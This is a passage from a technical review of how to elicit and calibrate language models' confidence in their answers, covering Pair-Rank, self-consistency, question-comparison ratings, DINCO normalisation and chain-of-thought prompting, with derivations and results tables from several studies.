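which is the probability of drawing $a$ first. Exponential waiting times have no memory, meaning that a clock that hasn't rung yet behaves as if it had just started. Once $a$ has rung, the others therefore begin a new race with the same rates, and $b$ wins it with probability $P(b)/(1-P(a))$. This is the rule for drawing without replacement, so the order in which the clocks ring has the same distribution as the order of the list. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, uses the same argument, and *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) states the result as a theorem.

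Now $u$ comes before $v$ exactly when $T_u < T_v$, and the other clocks make no difference:

$$P(T_u < T_v) = \int_0^\infty P(u)e^{-P(u)t}\,e^{-P(v)t}\,dt = \frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}.$$

The list shows only the first $K$ answers. If $u$ is in the list and $v$ is not, $u$ came first. If neither is there, the list contains no information about their order. Leaving out the lists with neither answer does not bias the comparison, because whether at least one of the two makes the list depends on when the first of their clocks rings, and for exponential clocks that time is independent of which clock rings first. Xiong and colleagues prove the formula differently. They consider the draw in which the first of the two answers appears and cancel the probability that remains at that point.

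Pair-Rank then chooses $P$ to maximize

$$\ell(P) = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{u,v}\mathbf{1}[u \succ_i v]\,\log\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}, \qquad \sum_a P(a) = 1,$$

where $u \succ_i v$ means that list $i$ ranks $u$ above $v$.

### Two worked examples

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and the model writes five lists. A leads in four and B in one. Pair-Rank chooses $p = P(A)$ to maximize $4\log p + \log(1-p)$. The derivative, $4/p - 1/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.8$, so A gets a confidence of 0.8. If A leads in all five lists, the function is $5\log p$, which keeps rising until $p = 1$. The estimate is then 1 even if the model wrote "A, 51%; B, 49%" every time.

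In both cases the result equals the share of lists in which A comes first, which is self-consistency. Pair-Rank can differ from self-consistency only when there are at least three distinct answers. The table compares the share of first places with Pair-Rank and with the exact Plackett-Luce likelihood for an example in which the model gives two guesses per response and the five lists are A-B, A-B, A-C, B-A and B-C.

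| Answer | Share of first places | Pair-Rank | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

C never ranks first, but it twice ranks second, ahead of another answer, so Pair-Rank gives it some probability and lowers the confidence in A. The exact likelihood of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of successive draws, as *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) describes for incomplete rankings. Pair-Rank differs slightly because it treats the comparisons within one list as independent, although they are not.

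Lower-ranked answers do not help when the same answer ranks first in every list. Raising that answer's probability improves the fit to every comparison that includes it, so the estimate is again 1. All three methods therefore give full confidence to a wrong answer that the model repeats five times.

### Does the model sample its guesses or sort them?

The derivation assumes that the model draws its guesses at random in proportion to their probability. But in their Top-K prompt, Xiong and colleagues asked for the guesses in order, from the most likely to the k-th most likely. A model that follows this instruction perfectly and assigns A a probability of 55% and B 45% will put A first every time, and Pair-Rank will turn a slight preference into certainty. The sorted order is the most probable single ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, as *Online Preselection with Context Information under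 the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) notes, but other rankings should also occur.

Sampling and sorting are two ends of a scale. One can draw a Plackett-Luce ranking by adding random noise to the logarithm of each probability and sorting the results, provided that the noise has a particular shape, called the Gumbel distribution. Let $s$ be the size of the noise, with $s = 1$ for the correct amount. The probability that $a$ comes first is then

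$$\frac{P(a)^{1/s}}{\sum_b P(b)^{1/s}}.$$

For the model with a 55% belief in A, A leads in 55% of lists when $s = 1$, in 60% when $s = 0.5$, in 88% when $s = 0.1$, and in all of them when there is no noise. More samples don't remove this exaggeration, because Pair-Rank converges on the exaggerated figure. The formula has the same form as temperature scaling with $\beta = 1/s$, so a user could correct the figure using questions with known answers, but not from the lists alone.

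At a sampling temperature of 0.7, the model's most likely answer comes first more often than its probability implies. Suppose an answer is a single token and the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. Sampling at 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 before rescaling, so A comes first about 88% of the time.

Five lists is also a small sample. Even if a model samples exactly as Pair-Rank assumes, an answer with a probability of 0.8 ranks first in all five lists about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) and gets an estimate of 1.

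### Results with five samples

Xiong and colleagues compared the three ways of combining responses on GPT-4, using the Top-K prompt and five responses per question. The table shows the results on six datasets: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), professional law, date problems, the plausibility of statements about sport, yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA), and business ethics.

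| Measure and method | GSM8K | Law | Dates | Sport | StrategyQA | Ethics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, self-consistency | 0.048 | 0.211 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.120 |
| ECE, Avg-Conf | 0.100 | 0.144 | 0.077 | 0.106 | 0.059 | 0.202 | 0.115 |
| ECE, Pair-Rank | 0.074 | 0.153 | 0.085 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.069 |
| AUROC, self-consistency | 0.844 | 0.662 | 0.689 | 0.603 | 0.654 | 0.563 | 0.669 |
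| AUROC, Avg-Conf | 0.410 | 0.680 | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.705 | 0.844 | 0.669 |
| AUROC, Pair-Rank | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.619 | 0.621 | 0.676 | 0.676 |

The mean ECE for Avg-Conf in this table is the average of its six values. The paper reports 0.148 instead, although its other five means match their rows. A single misprinted value could explain the difference, because the printed mean and variance would both be right if the ECE on either GSM8K or sport were 0.20 higher. Depending on which mean is correct, Avg-Conf was on average either slightly better calibrated than self-consistency or somewhat worse. Pair-Rank had the lowest mean ECE in either case.

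Pair-Rank's advantage was in calibration. Its mean ECE was a little over half that of self-consistency, while the mean AUROCs of all three methods were within 0.01 of each other. But Avg-Conf had the highest AUROC on every dataset except GSM8K, where it scored below chance. Without GSM8K, its mean AUROC is 0.72, compared with 0.65 for Pair-Rank and 0.63 for self-consistency. Xiong and colleagues recommend Pair-Rank for accurate probabilities and Avg-Conf for detecting errors, and the results on the other five datasets fit that advice.

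Pair-Rank's formula alone cannot explain its large gains on sport and StrategyQA. These questions have only two possible answers, and with two answers, maximizing the formula gives the same confidence as self-consistency. If both methods used the same lists, they should have had the same ECE, but Pair-Rank's was 0.028 and 0.035 while self-consistency's was above 0.13 on both. One possible cause is that the numerical search for the maximum stopped early. When one answer comes first in every list, a gradual search moves its probability toward 1 without reaching it, so stopping early gives a lower probability. Another possible cause is that Xiong and colleagues define self-consistency as agreement with an original answer, which the model may have given separately from the lists. Either way, the gains on these two datasets are weak evidence that the order of the guesses reveals the model's probabilities.

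The gains from sampling itself are easier to interpret. Xiong and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 a CoT prompt and compared the confidence it stated in a single response with self-consistency across five responses.

| Dataset (GPT-3.5, CoT) | ECE, one → five responses | AUROC, one → five responses |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.101 → 0.063 | 0.548 → 0.927 |
| Law | 0.397 → 0.260 | 0.522 → 0.656 |
| Dates | 0.234 → 0.170 | 0.574 → 0.668 |
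| StrategyQA | 0.220 → 0.233 | 0.598 → 0.608 |
| Ethics | 0.300 → 0.207 | 0.560 → 0.790 |

On GSM8K, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but agreement among responses separated them very well. Xiong and colleagues observe that correct responses tend to agree while incorrect ones vary. This pattern suits arithmetic because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, each giving a different result. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so incorrect responses agree more easily, which may be why StrategyQA hardly improved.

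Weighting the same five responses by stated confidence improved the averages slightly. Mean ECE fell from 0.187 with self-consistency to 0.148 with Avg-Conf, and mean AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.745. On GSM8K, Avg-Conf had an AUROC of 0.925. GPT-4's 0.410 looks odd in comparison, although GPT-4 had the Top-K prompt and did not reason first.

Xiong and colleagues also varied the responses by adding a misleading hint to each repeat of the question, such as "I vaguely remember the answer is" followed by a random answer. They then counted how often GPT-3.5 kept its original answer. This gave a slightly lower mean ECE than random sampling (0.173 against 0.187) and a lower AUROC (0.696 against 0.730).

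### What sampling costs

Generating more responses takes more computation but brings diminishing improvement. When Xiong and colleagues used misleading hints and increased the number of responses from 1 to 13, the improvement became marginal at the higher numbers, and ECE on business ethics was generally lowest at a moderate number.

The compute needed for sampling matters more for reasoning models, because each sample repeats a long chain of reasoning. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, allowing up to 60,000 tokens per sample. It compared self-consistency, the average stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer, and the plain average of those two scores. The table shows AUROC averaged over models and tasks.

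| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 | Self-consistency, 8 | Combined, 2 | Combined, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science, engineering and economics | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

On average, combining the two scores with two samples worked better than using either score alone with eight. Law was an exception, where the combination scored 0.654 with two samples and self-consistency scored 0.668 with eight. Unlike Avg-Conf, the combination still uses the stated percentages when all the samples agree. With two samples, self-consistency can only be 0.5 or 1, so most of the finer differences in confidence come from the percentages.

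The large gain that GPT-3.5 showed on GSM8K did not recur. Self-consistency with five samples had an AUROC of 0.682 there, about the same as the 0.687 from a single stated confidence. Del and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may already consider and reject alternatives within one response, so further samples would add less information. They measured only AUROC, so their results do not show whether any of these scores was calibrated.

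### Comparing questions instead of answers

Pair-Rank orders the possible answers to one question. Shrivastava and colleagues apply the same idea across different questions. The model first answers every question in a set. They then show it two of the questions with its answers and ask which one it is more confident it answered correctly. Each question is compared with several others chosen at random, and a rating system like those used for chess players turns the results into scores.

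One of the three rating systems that Shrivastava and colleagues tried, Bradley-Terry, uses the same formula as Pair-Rank. Question $i$ beats question $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$, and the scores $s$ are chosen to best fit the comparisons. They also penalize extreme scores, which Pair-Rank does not do. In the example where A leads B five times out of five, a penalty of this form with a weight of 1 would give A a probability of about 0.84 instead of 1, though the figure depends on the weight.

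They tested five models on 14 multiple-choice datasets, with 250 questions from each. Their main metric was an accuracy-coverage measure, the type Tian and colleagues used. The table shows the gain in percentage points from comparing questions over each of two baselines, using the best rating system for each model. One baseline is a directly stated confidence, and the other is a score that combines answers and stated confidence from 15 samples.

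| Model | Gain over stated confidence | Gain over 15 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The gains over stated confidence reflect better discrimination, because the answers are the same. They support the premise that models compare more reliably than they rate, at least for these five models from 2023 and 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained little because its stated confidence was already good. The advantage over repeated sampling also varied by subject. For Llama, comparisons did better on all the science and mathematics sets, but sampling did better on all three commonsense sets. On CommonsenseQA, for example, sampling scored 0.920 and comparisons scored at most 0.870.

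Much of the information seems to come from how hard the questions are. When GPT-4o compared questions without seeing its answers, its score fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, not far below the 84.0% from stated confidence. Asking it to reason step by step before each comparison lowered the score slightly, to 86.8%, and sometimes led it to invent evidence and become confident in both answers.

These gains required up to 15 comparisons per question. With five comparisons, the advantage over the same number of samples was 0.9 points for GPT-4o and 2.2 for Llama. The method also needs a set of other questions to compare with, and its scores are not probabilities. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale them so that the lowest-ranked question in the set gets 0 and the highest gets 1, even if the model answered every question correctly.

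## Why would listing alternatives reduce overconfidence?

A model usually states less confidence in its best answer when it has to name several. The other answers may lead it to consider counter-evidence, or they may take a share of the probability. Models may also tend to accept any plausible claim about a subject they know little about, and rating rival answers would expose this. These explanations predict different effects on discrimination, so experiments can partly distinguish them.

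### Counter-evidence, sharing and suggestibility

The counter-evidence explanation comes from research on people. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that people are overconfident because, when they assess their confidence, they try to justify the answer they have chosen, focusing on evidence for it and disregarding evidence against it. In the first experiment, people had to list reasons for and against each of the two possible answers to a question. *Known Unknowns* (2015) traces "consider the alternative", a successful technique for reducing overconfidence, to this paper. The technique does not always work. Asking lawyers why they might not achieve their goals in a case did not improve their calibration.

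Tian and colleagues took the idea for their Top-K prompt from this literature, citing a 1985 paper by Lord, Lepper and Preston on "considering the opposite" in social judgment and a 2000 paper by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer on using the same strategy to reduce anchoring, the pull of an initial number on later estimates. If listing alternatives helps a model retrieve evidence against its answer, AUROC should rise, because confidence should fall most on wrong answers, which usually have more evidence against them.

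The analogy is loose, though. The 1980 experiment asked people for reasons when they could already see both answers, whereas the original Top-K prompt asks a model for more answers and tells it not to give reasons.

Listing alternatives can lower average confidence even if the model considers nothing new, because the guesses have to share the available probability. If a model gives 0.10 to each of three other guesses and keeps the total at 1, its best guess can get at most 0.70. If confidence falls by a similar amount on every question, the order of the scores stays the same and so does AUROC.

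*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) proposes the remaining explanation, which it calls suggestibility. A model that knows little about a claim may become more confident in it just because the claim appears in the prompt. For example, a model that does not know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% to 1980 in one query and 60% to 1990 in another. These ratings total more than 100%, so at least one is too high. On this account, comparing the ratings should reduce confidence most where the model knows least. The model also tends to get those questions wrong, so AUROC should rise.

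### Does seeing other answers help a model judge one?

The order in which the model writes a Top-K list counts against the counter-evidence explanation. In the one-stage form, the model states the probability of its first guess before it writes the other guesses, so writing them can't have lowered it. Yet this form produced the large improvements in ECE in 2023, and the two-stage form, which lists all the guesses first, did no better overall. Discrimination also hardly changed in those experiments. The model could still represent rival answers internally before it writes them, so the order doesn't rule out the explanation.

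A more direct test is to show a model other answers without asking for a probability on each. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with their base models. They sampled an answer, put it into a new prompt as a proposed answer, and asked the model whether it was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "True", which they call P(True), as its confidence in the answer.

In another version, the prompt first showed five answers that the model had sampled for the same question. In one example, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model has to judge whether James Monroe is right.

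Showing the model the samples clearly improved its judgments on short-answer tasks such as trivia and arithmetic, but helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems. The best Brier scores came from combining the samples with 20 solved examples of the judging task. These examples mainly improved calibration. Without them, P(True) tended to stay near 50%, even where it separated right from wrong answers well.

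The five samples also show the model how often each answer appears, so the improvement may not support the counter-evidence explanation. Jefferson appears twice and Monroe once, and the model can use this agreement much as a user does with self-consistency, a resemblance that Kadavath and colleagues note. Reliance on agreement might also explain why the samples helped less with programs and long solutions, since two correct programs rarely look alike.

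Wang and colleagues ran similar comparisons in their study of questions with several correct answers. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B judged its own answers with and without a set of candidate answers in the prompt. The confidence figures and AUROCs cover only the questions with one correct answer, on which the model was right 48% of the time.

| How the model judged its answer | Mean confidence, without → with candidates | AUROC, without → with candidates |
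|---|---|---|
| P(True), from token probability | 79.2% → 88.1% | 0.729 → 0.760 |
| P(True), from repeated sampling | 79.3% → 88.1% | 0.681 → 0.626 |
| Stated percentage | 63.6% → 64.5% | 0.665 → 0.665 |

Seeing the candidates did not reduce overconfidence on any of the three measures. It raised P(True) by about nine points when the model was already far too confident. Discrimination improved on one measure, got worse on another and did not change on the third, the stated percentage. Alternatives can therefore help a model judge an answer, but this result is no reason to expect that just seeing them will lower its confidence.

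### Evidence that answers share the probability

The explanation that the guesses share the probability fits the Top-K results better. On the same questions, asking Llama for several guesses instead of one lowered its mean confidence by 13 points but raised AUROC only from 0.584 to 0.607. Experiments by Wang, Ma and Liu also support this explanation, since a longer list improved calibration only when the prompt required the probabilities to sum to 1.

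The two explanations are easier to tell apart on questions with several correct answers. Suppose a question asks for one winner of an award that six people have won. The other five winners are not evidence against the first, so considering them gives a model no reason to lower its confidence. If the model shares its confidence among the answers, however, its confidence in each should fall. This fits the results for Llama, whose Top-K confidence was 25 points lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one.

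Listing alternatives only tends to make the model share probability among them, because the Top-K prompt allows a total above 1. Even a total of exactly 1 is weak evidence that the model can tell the answers apart. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model that sees all the answers together can make the numbers add up by simple arithmetic. The same model might accept every answer if asked about each one separately.

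### An experiment on suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. They had Qwen3-8B generate ten answers to each question, then asked it in a separate query for each answer whether that answer was correct, and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They added the ten ratings for each question, giving less weight to answers that repeated one another. The total could range from 0 to 10.

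If the model's confidence reflected the gaps in its knowledge, it would reject all ten answers to a question it could not answer, for a total near 0, and accept one answer to a question it could, for a total near 1. If its mistakes were firm misconceptions, it would accept one wrong answer and reject the rest, so totals would be similar whether it was right or wrong. If it were suggestible, totals would be higher on the questions it gets wrong.

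Some questions the model got wrong did have totals near 0, but others had very high totals, and both the mean and median totals were higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Many questions it got right also had totals above 1, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute to educated guesses that happened to be correct. They found the same pattern with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models, and with claims from model-written biographies.

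The experiment shows that inflated totals are associated with wrong answers, but not that a claim's appearance in the prompt causes the inflation. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also discuss work by Zhu and Griffiths, who attribute incoherent probabilities to a model using the same prior for every judgment. For example, if a model moves each of ten probabilities halfway toward 50%, and the originals sum to 1, the new ones sum to 3, even if the claim's appearance in the prompt has no effect.

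However, a pull toward 50% can't explain the most extreme cases. One SimpleQA question is how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. GPT-4.1 answered 2 with 100% confidence, but the correct answer is 3. When asked separately about the other whole numbers from 1 to 10, it gave 80% each to 5 and 10, and 100% to each of the rest.

### How DINCO corrects the ratings

Wang and Stengel-Eskin turn these totals into a correction called Distractor-Normalized Coherence, or DINCO. It assumes that a model has an underlying confidence in each answer and that the stated rating is this confidence multiplied by a factor $\beta$. The factor varies between questions but is roughly the same for all answers to one question, since those answers draw on the same knowledge. If exactly one of the rated answers is right, the underlying confidences sum to 1 and the ratings sum to $\beta$, so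 dividing each rating by the total recovers the underlying confidence.

The model first gives its main answer and then produces alternatives, called distractors. When the user can control how the model generates text, DINCO finds distinct distractors efficiently with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers in parallel. If an API returns only the most probable tokens at each position, DINCO approximates beam search by starting new answers from those tokens. If the API returns only text, DINCO prompts the model for a Top-K list and discards the probabilities. For a longer text such as a biography, DINCO splits the text into claims and prompts the model for plausible false versions of each.

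The model then rates every answer in a separate query. Let $r_0$ be its rating for the main answer and $r_j$ its rating for distractor $j$. The normalised confidence is

$$C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r_0}{\max\bigl(1,\; r_0+\sum_j r_j\,u_j\,d_j\bigr)}.$$

The weights $u_j$ and $d_j$ come from a small separate model that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. $u_j$ is 1 divided by the summed probabilities that each distractor, including $j$ itself, implies distractor $j$, so two distractors that mean the same thing each count half. $d_j$ is the probability that distractor $j$ contradicts the main answer, averaged over both directions. Taking the maximum with 1 prevents the division from raising confidence when the language model rejects most of the answers.

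Suppose the model rates its answer at 0.8 and two alternatives at 0.6 and 0.2, and all the weights are 1. The ratings add up to 1.6, so normalising lowers the model's confidence in its answer to 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. On another question, it rates its answer at 0.9 and two alternatives at 0.05 each. These ratings add up to 1, so its confidence stays at 0.9. Normalising therefore widens the gap between the two answers from 10 points to 40. It can also separate two answers that had the same rating, which is impossible with a method such as temperature scaling that applies the same correction to every rating.

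A question about the film *The Living Daylights* shows why the weights matter. Asked what a character kept in her cello case, Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" and rated it at 100%, the same rating it gave a bomb and a stash of drugs. It also accepted a jar of pickles and a jar of pickled gherkins, but each counts about half because they are nearly the same answer. "A secret weapon" got 97% but adds little to the total because it does not contradict "A gun". The weighted total was 5.91, which lowered confidence in "A gun" to 17%. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so "A gun" was at least close. For GPT-4.1's answer about the mufti, the total was 9.56 and confidence fell to 10%.

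DINCO's final score also includes agreement among samples:

$$C_{\text{DINCO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_{\text{SC}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C_{\text{norm}},$$

where $C_{\text{SC}}$ is the self-consistency of the main answer. The two halves contain different information, because a model's most probable answer is often not the one it rates highest. The two differed on 408 of the 1,000 trivia questions. If the answer rated at 0.8 in the example above also appears in 60% of the samples, its DINCO score is 0.55.

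### Results against self-consistency

Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave the methods comparable budgets. Self-consistency used ten samples, normalising used ten answers, and DINCO used five samples and five distractors. The table shows ECE and AUROC on TriviaQA for four small models that stated their confidence as a percentage.

| Model (ECE / AUROC) | One rating | Top-10 list | Normalised ratings | Self-consistency | DINCO |
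|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.310 / 0.791 | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.232 / 0.870 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.117 / 0.857 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.364 / 0.697 | 0.538 / 0.596 | 0.069 / 0.812 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.170 / 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.226 / 0.773 | 0.146 / 0.678 | 0.183 / 0.825 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.037 / 0.857 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.311 / 0.731 | 0.254 / 0.786 | 0.267 / 0.787 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.101 / 0.791 |

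Normalising raised AUROC for every model, by 0.05 to 0.12 over a single rating. The answers are the same in both cases, so the gain comes from confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones. This fits the suggestibility explanation, which predicts larger corrections on questions a model gets wrong. It is hard to explain if every answer loses a similar share of its probability.

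The Top-10 list gave much less consistent results. For the two Qwen models, both ECE and AUROC were worse than with a single rating. Llama's ECE improved but its AUROC fell, while Gemma improved on both. Some of these differences may come from changes in accuracy, because a list can lead the model to a different best answer.

DINCO had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than self-consistency for all four models. But adding self-consistency to the normalised ratings does not always help. For Qwen3-1.7B, it raised ECE from 0.069 to 0.170.

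With the Yes-or-No ratings from the suggestibility experiment, DINCO gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.236 and 0.785 for self-consistency with ten samples. Raising the number of samples to 100 barely improved self-consistency. More samples measure the rate of agreement more precisely, but they can't help when a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Even with 100 samples, self-consistency still gave the same confidence to both questions in about 17% of pairs, compared with 0.2% for DINCO.

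DINCO uses slightly more computation than the comparison of 10 calls with 100 suggests, because the model also has to rate each distractor. It used 32% more computation than self-consistency with ten samples, but self-consistency with 100 samples still used 7.6 times as much as DINCO. Having the model rate each distractor right after writing it reduced the extra computation from 32% to 10%, with similar calibration.

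On claims from biographies written by Qwen3-8B, DINCO was better calibrated than self-consistency, with an ECE of 0.076 compared with 0.162, but its AUROC was no higher (0.767 compared with 0.771).

The results for commercial models depend on whether the user can see token probabilities. The table shows results for two models on SimpleQA. "Text only" means the distractors come from a Top-10 list and the model states its ratings as percentages.

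| Method (ECE / AUROC) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 list | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.535 / 0.566 |
| Normalised ratings, text only | 0.213 / 0.607 | 0.208 / 0.595 |
| Self-consistency | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
| DINCO, text only | 0.161 / 0.605 | 0.079 / 0.697 |
| DINCO with token probabilities | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

The first two rows use the same kind of list but differ in how the model rates the answers. Separate ratings greatly reduced ECE, while AUROC fell slightly for GPT-4.1 and rose slightly for Gemini. The text-only version of DINCO was better calibrated than self-consistency but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4.1's ratings for the mufti question suggest a reason. When a model rates nearly every answer 100%, there is little information for normalising to recover. A user who sees only text and wants to find errors would have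 done better with self-consistency on these questions.

### When normalising fails

Normalising has no effect if the distractors are weak. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, rates this at 0.9, and rates Oslo and Lima at 0.01 each. The total is 0.92, so the formula divides by 1 and leaves the wrong answer at 0.9. A better distractor helps only if the model rates it high enough to bring the total above 1. If the model rates Canberra at only 0.05, the total is still below 1 and the confidence in Sydney stays at 0.9.

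Normalising also cannot detect that the right answer is missing from the set. If a model rates three wrong answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ratings already sum to 1, so normalising leaves the highest at 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues encountered a related problem when they replaced one option with "none of the above". Their models were biased against this option, which requires rejecting all the others, whereas choosing among the others only requires judging which is most plausible.

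Overlapping distractors cause the opposite problem by inflating the total, which pushes confidence too low. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed the weights for overlap and contradiction, the ECE of the normalised Yes-or-No ratings rose from 0.171 to 0.358 for Qwen3-8B, and AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.778.

### Questions with several right answers

Normalising also assumes that only one answer is right. If six correct answers were each rated at 0.95, normalising would lower each rating to about 0.17. DINCO's contradiction weight could prevent this if the separate model classified the answers as compatible, but Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the method mainly on questions with a single reference answer.

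Agreement among samples has the same weakness. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks a number at random, it is right about three times in four, but its answers almost never agree. Wang and colleagues describe a model asked to name a headache drug. Of its 20 sampled answers, 18 are correct, but six name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen, so acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.3.

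The table uses AUROC for Llama 3.1 70B to show how much discrimination each method loses when questions with different numbers of correct answers are mixed.

| Method | Questions with one correct answer | Mixture of one, two, four and six |
|---|---|---|
| Single guess with stated confidence | 0.584 | 0.558 |
| Top-K | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| P(True), from token probability | 0.729 | 0.667 |
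| P(True) with candidate answers | 0.760 | 0.711 |
| Summed answer probabilities | 0.805 | 0.767 |

Top-K falls below chance on the mixture, where its higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. Agreement declines less and remains far better than either form of stated confidence.

This problem can be worse for larger models because they can give more of the correct answers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, confidence based on agreement was 15.4 points lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 5.6 points lower. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in programming, where the variety of a model's answers predicted its errors less well as models grew. The larger models solved harder problems and often wrote several different programs that worked.

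The last row of the table shows the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose. They sample several answers and add up the model's probabilities for them, so that two good answers both add to the confidence instead of splitting it. If these probabilities were normalised to sum to 1, every question would get a confidence of 1 and AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The gain over agreement is small, and the method needs token probabilities. It also gives a single score for the whole question, so it can't show which of the sampled answers is wrong.

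## Does asking for step-by-step reasoning improve stated confidence?

Unlike a Top-K prompt, which asks for several answers, a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. CoT prompts are best known for raising accuracy on problems that take several steps. Xiong and colleagues also tested them for eliciting confidence, reasoning that if a model understands a problem better, it might also judge its own certainty better. The experiments below mostly use ordinary chat models, which reason at length only when prompted to.

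### Where the reasoning goes

Reasoning that comes before the answer can change both the answer and the stated confidence, while reasoning that comes between the answer and the confidence can change only the confidence. Tian and colleagues tested both placements, and *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) makes the same distinction for models that take images as well as text. Xiong and colleagues had the model judge its confidence in a separate chat, where it saw the question and its answer but not how it had arrived at the answer. They call this self-probing and base it on the observation that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Of the prompts they tried on GPT-4, self-probing outperformed a plain request most consistently.

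A model can also state its confidence before it reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that this confidence is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards is about whether its particular answer is right.

The multi-step prompt of Xiong and colleagues asks for a confidence $C_i$ in each of $n$ steps and multiplies them:

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i.$$

Multiplying ten step confidences of 0.95 gives about 0.60, while multiplying five gives about 0.77, so the product depends on how many steps the model divides its work into. If each $C_i$ is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that every step is right. That can be lower than the probability of a right answer, because a solution with a faulty step sometimes still reaches the right answer. If the model states 100% for every step, the product is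 also 100%.

### Three ways to shrink the gap

A CoT prompt can shrink the overconfidence gap by raising accuracy or by lowering confidence. If it lowers confidence mainly on wrong answers, it also improves discrimination.

Suppose a model always states 95% confidence, which is close to how the small chat models in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* behave. If reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 35 points to 5, and the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09. The user gets far fewer wrong answers, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because the stated confidence still doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

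Discrimination can get worse even when accuracy and calibration improve. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without reasoning. It gets 60 right at 90% confidence, 30 wrong at 50% and 10 wrong at 90%, for an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of about 0.88. Reasoning then corrects the 30 answers given at 50% and raises their confidence to 90%. Now 90 answers are right, all 100 have a confidence of 90%, and the ECE is zero. But AUROC has dropped to 0.5, because the 10 remaining mistakes have the same confidence as the right answers. A fall in AUROC after reasoning therefore doesn't always mean that the model has become worse at judging any given answer.

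### Factual questions

Tian and colleagues tested CoT only on GPT-3.5. The table gives the ECE for prompts that ask for a single guess.

| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, no reasoning | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two stages, no reasoning | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Two stages, reasoning before the guess | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |

Adding reasoning to the two-stage prompt lowered ECE by 0.01 to 0.02 on each dataset, but the plain one-stage prompt still did better than both. After temperature scaling, the two-stage prompt had a lower ECE without reasoning on all three datasets. On the accuracy-coverage measure, reasoning helped on TruthfulQA (0.551 against 0.483), made little difference on SciQ and hurt on TriviaQA (0.830 against 0.855).

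Tian and colleagues also tried asking the model to reason in a one-stage prompt, and to reason between giving its guess and its probability. Neither noticeably improved calibration on any dataset.

This was a weak test of CoT, because the two-stage template asks for a one-sentence explanation and the questions mostly call for recall. Reasoning in steps can't supply the name of a prize winner if the model never learned it. Tian and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to questions that need a lot of reasoning.

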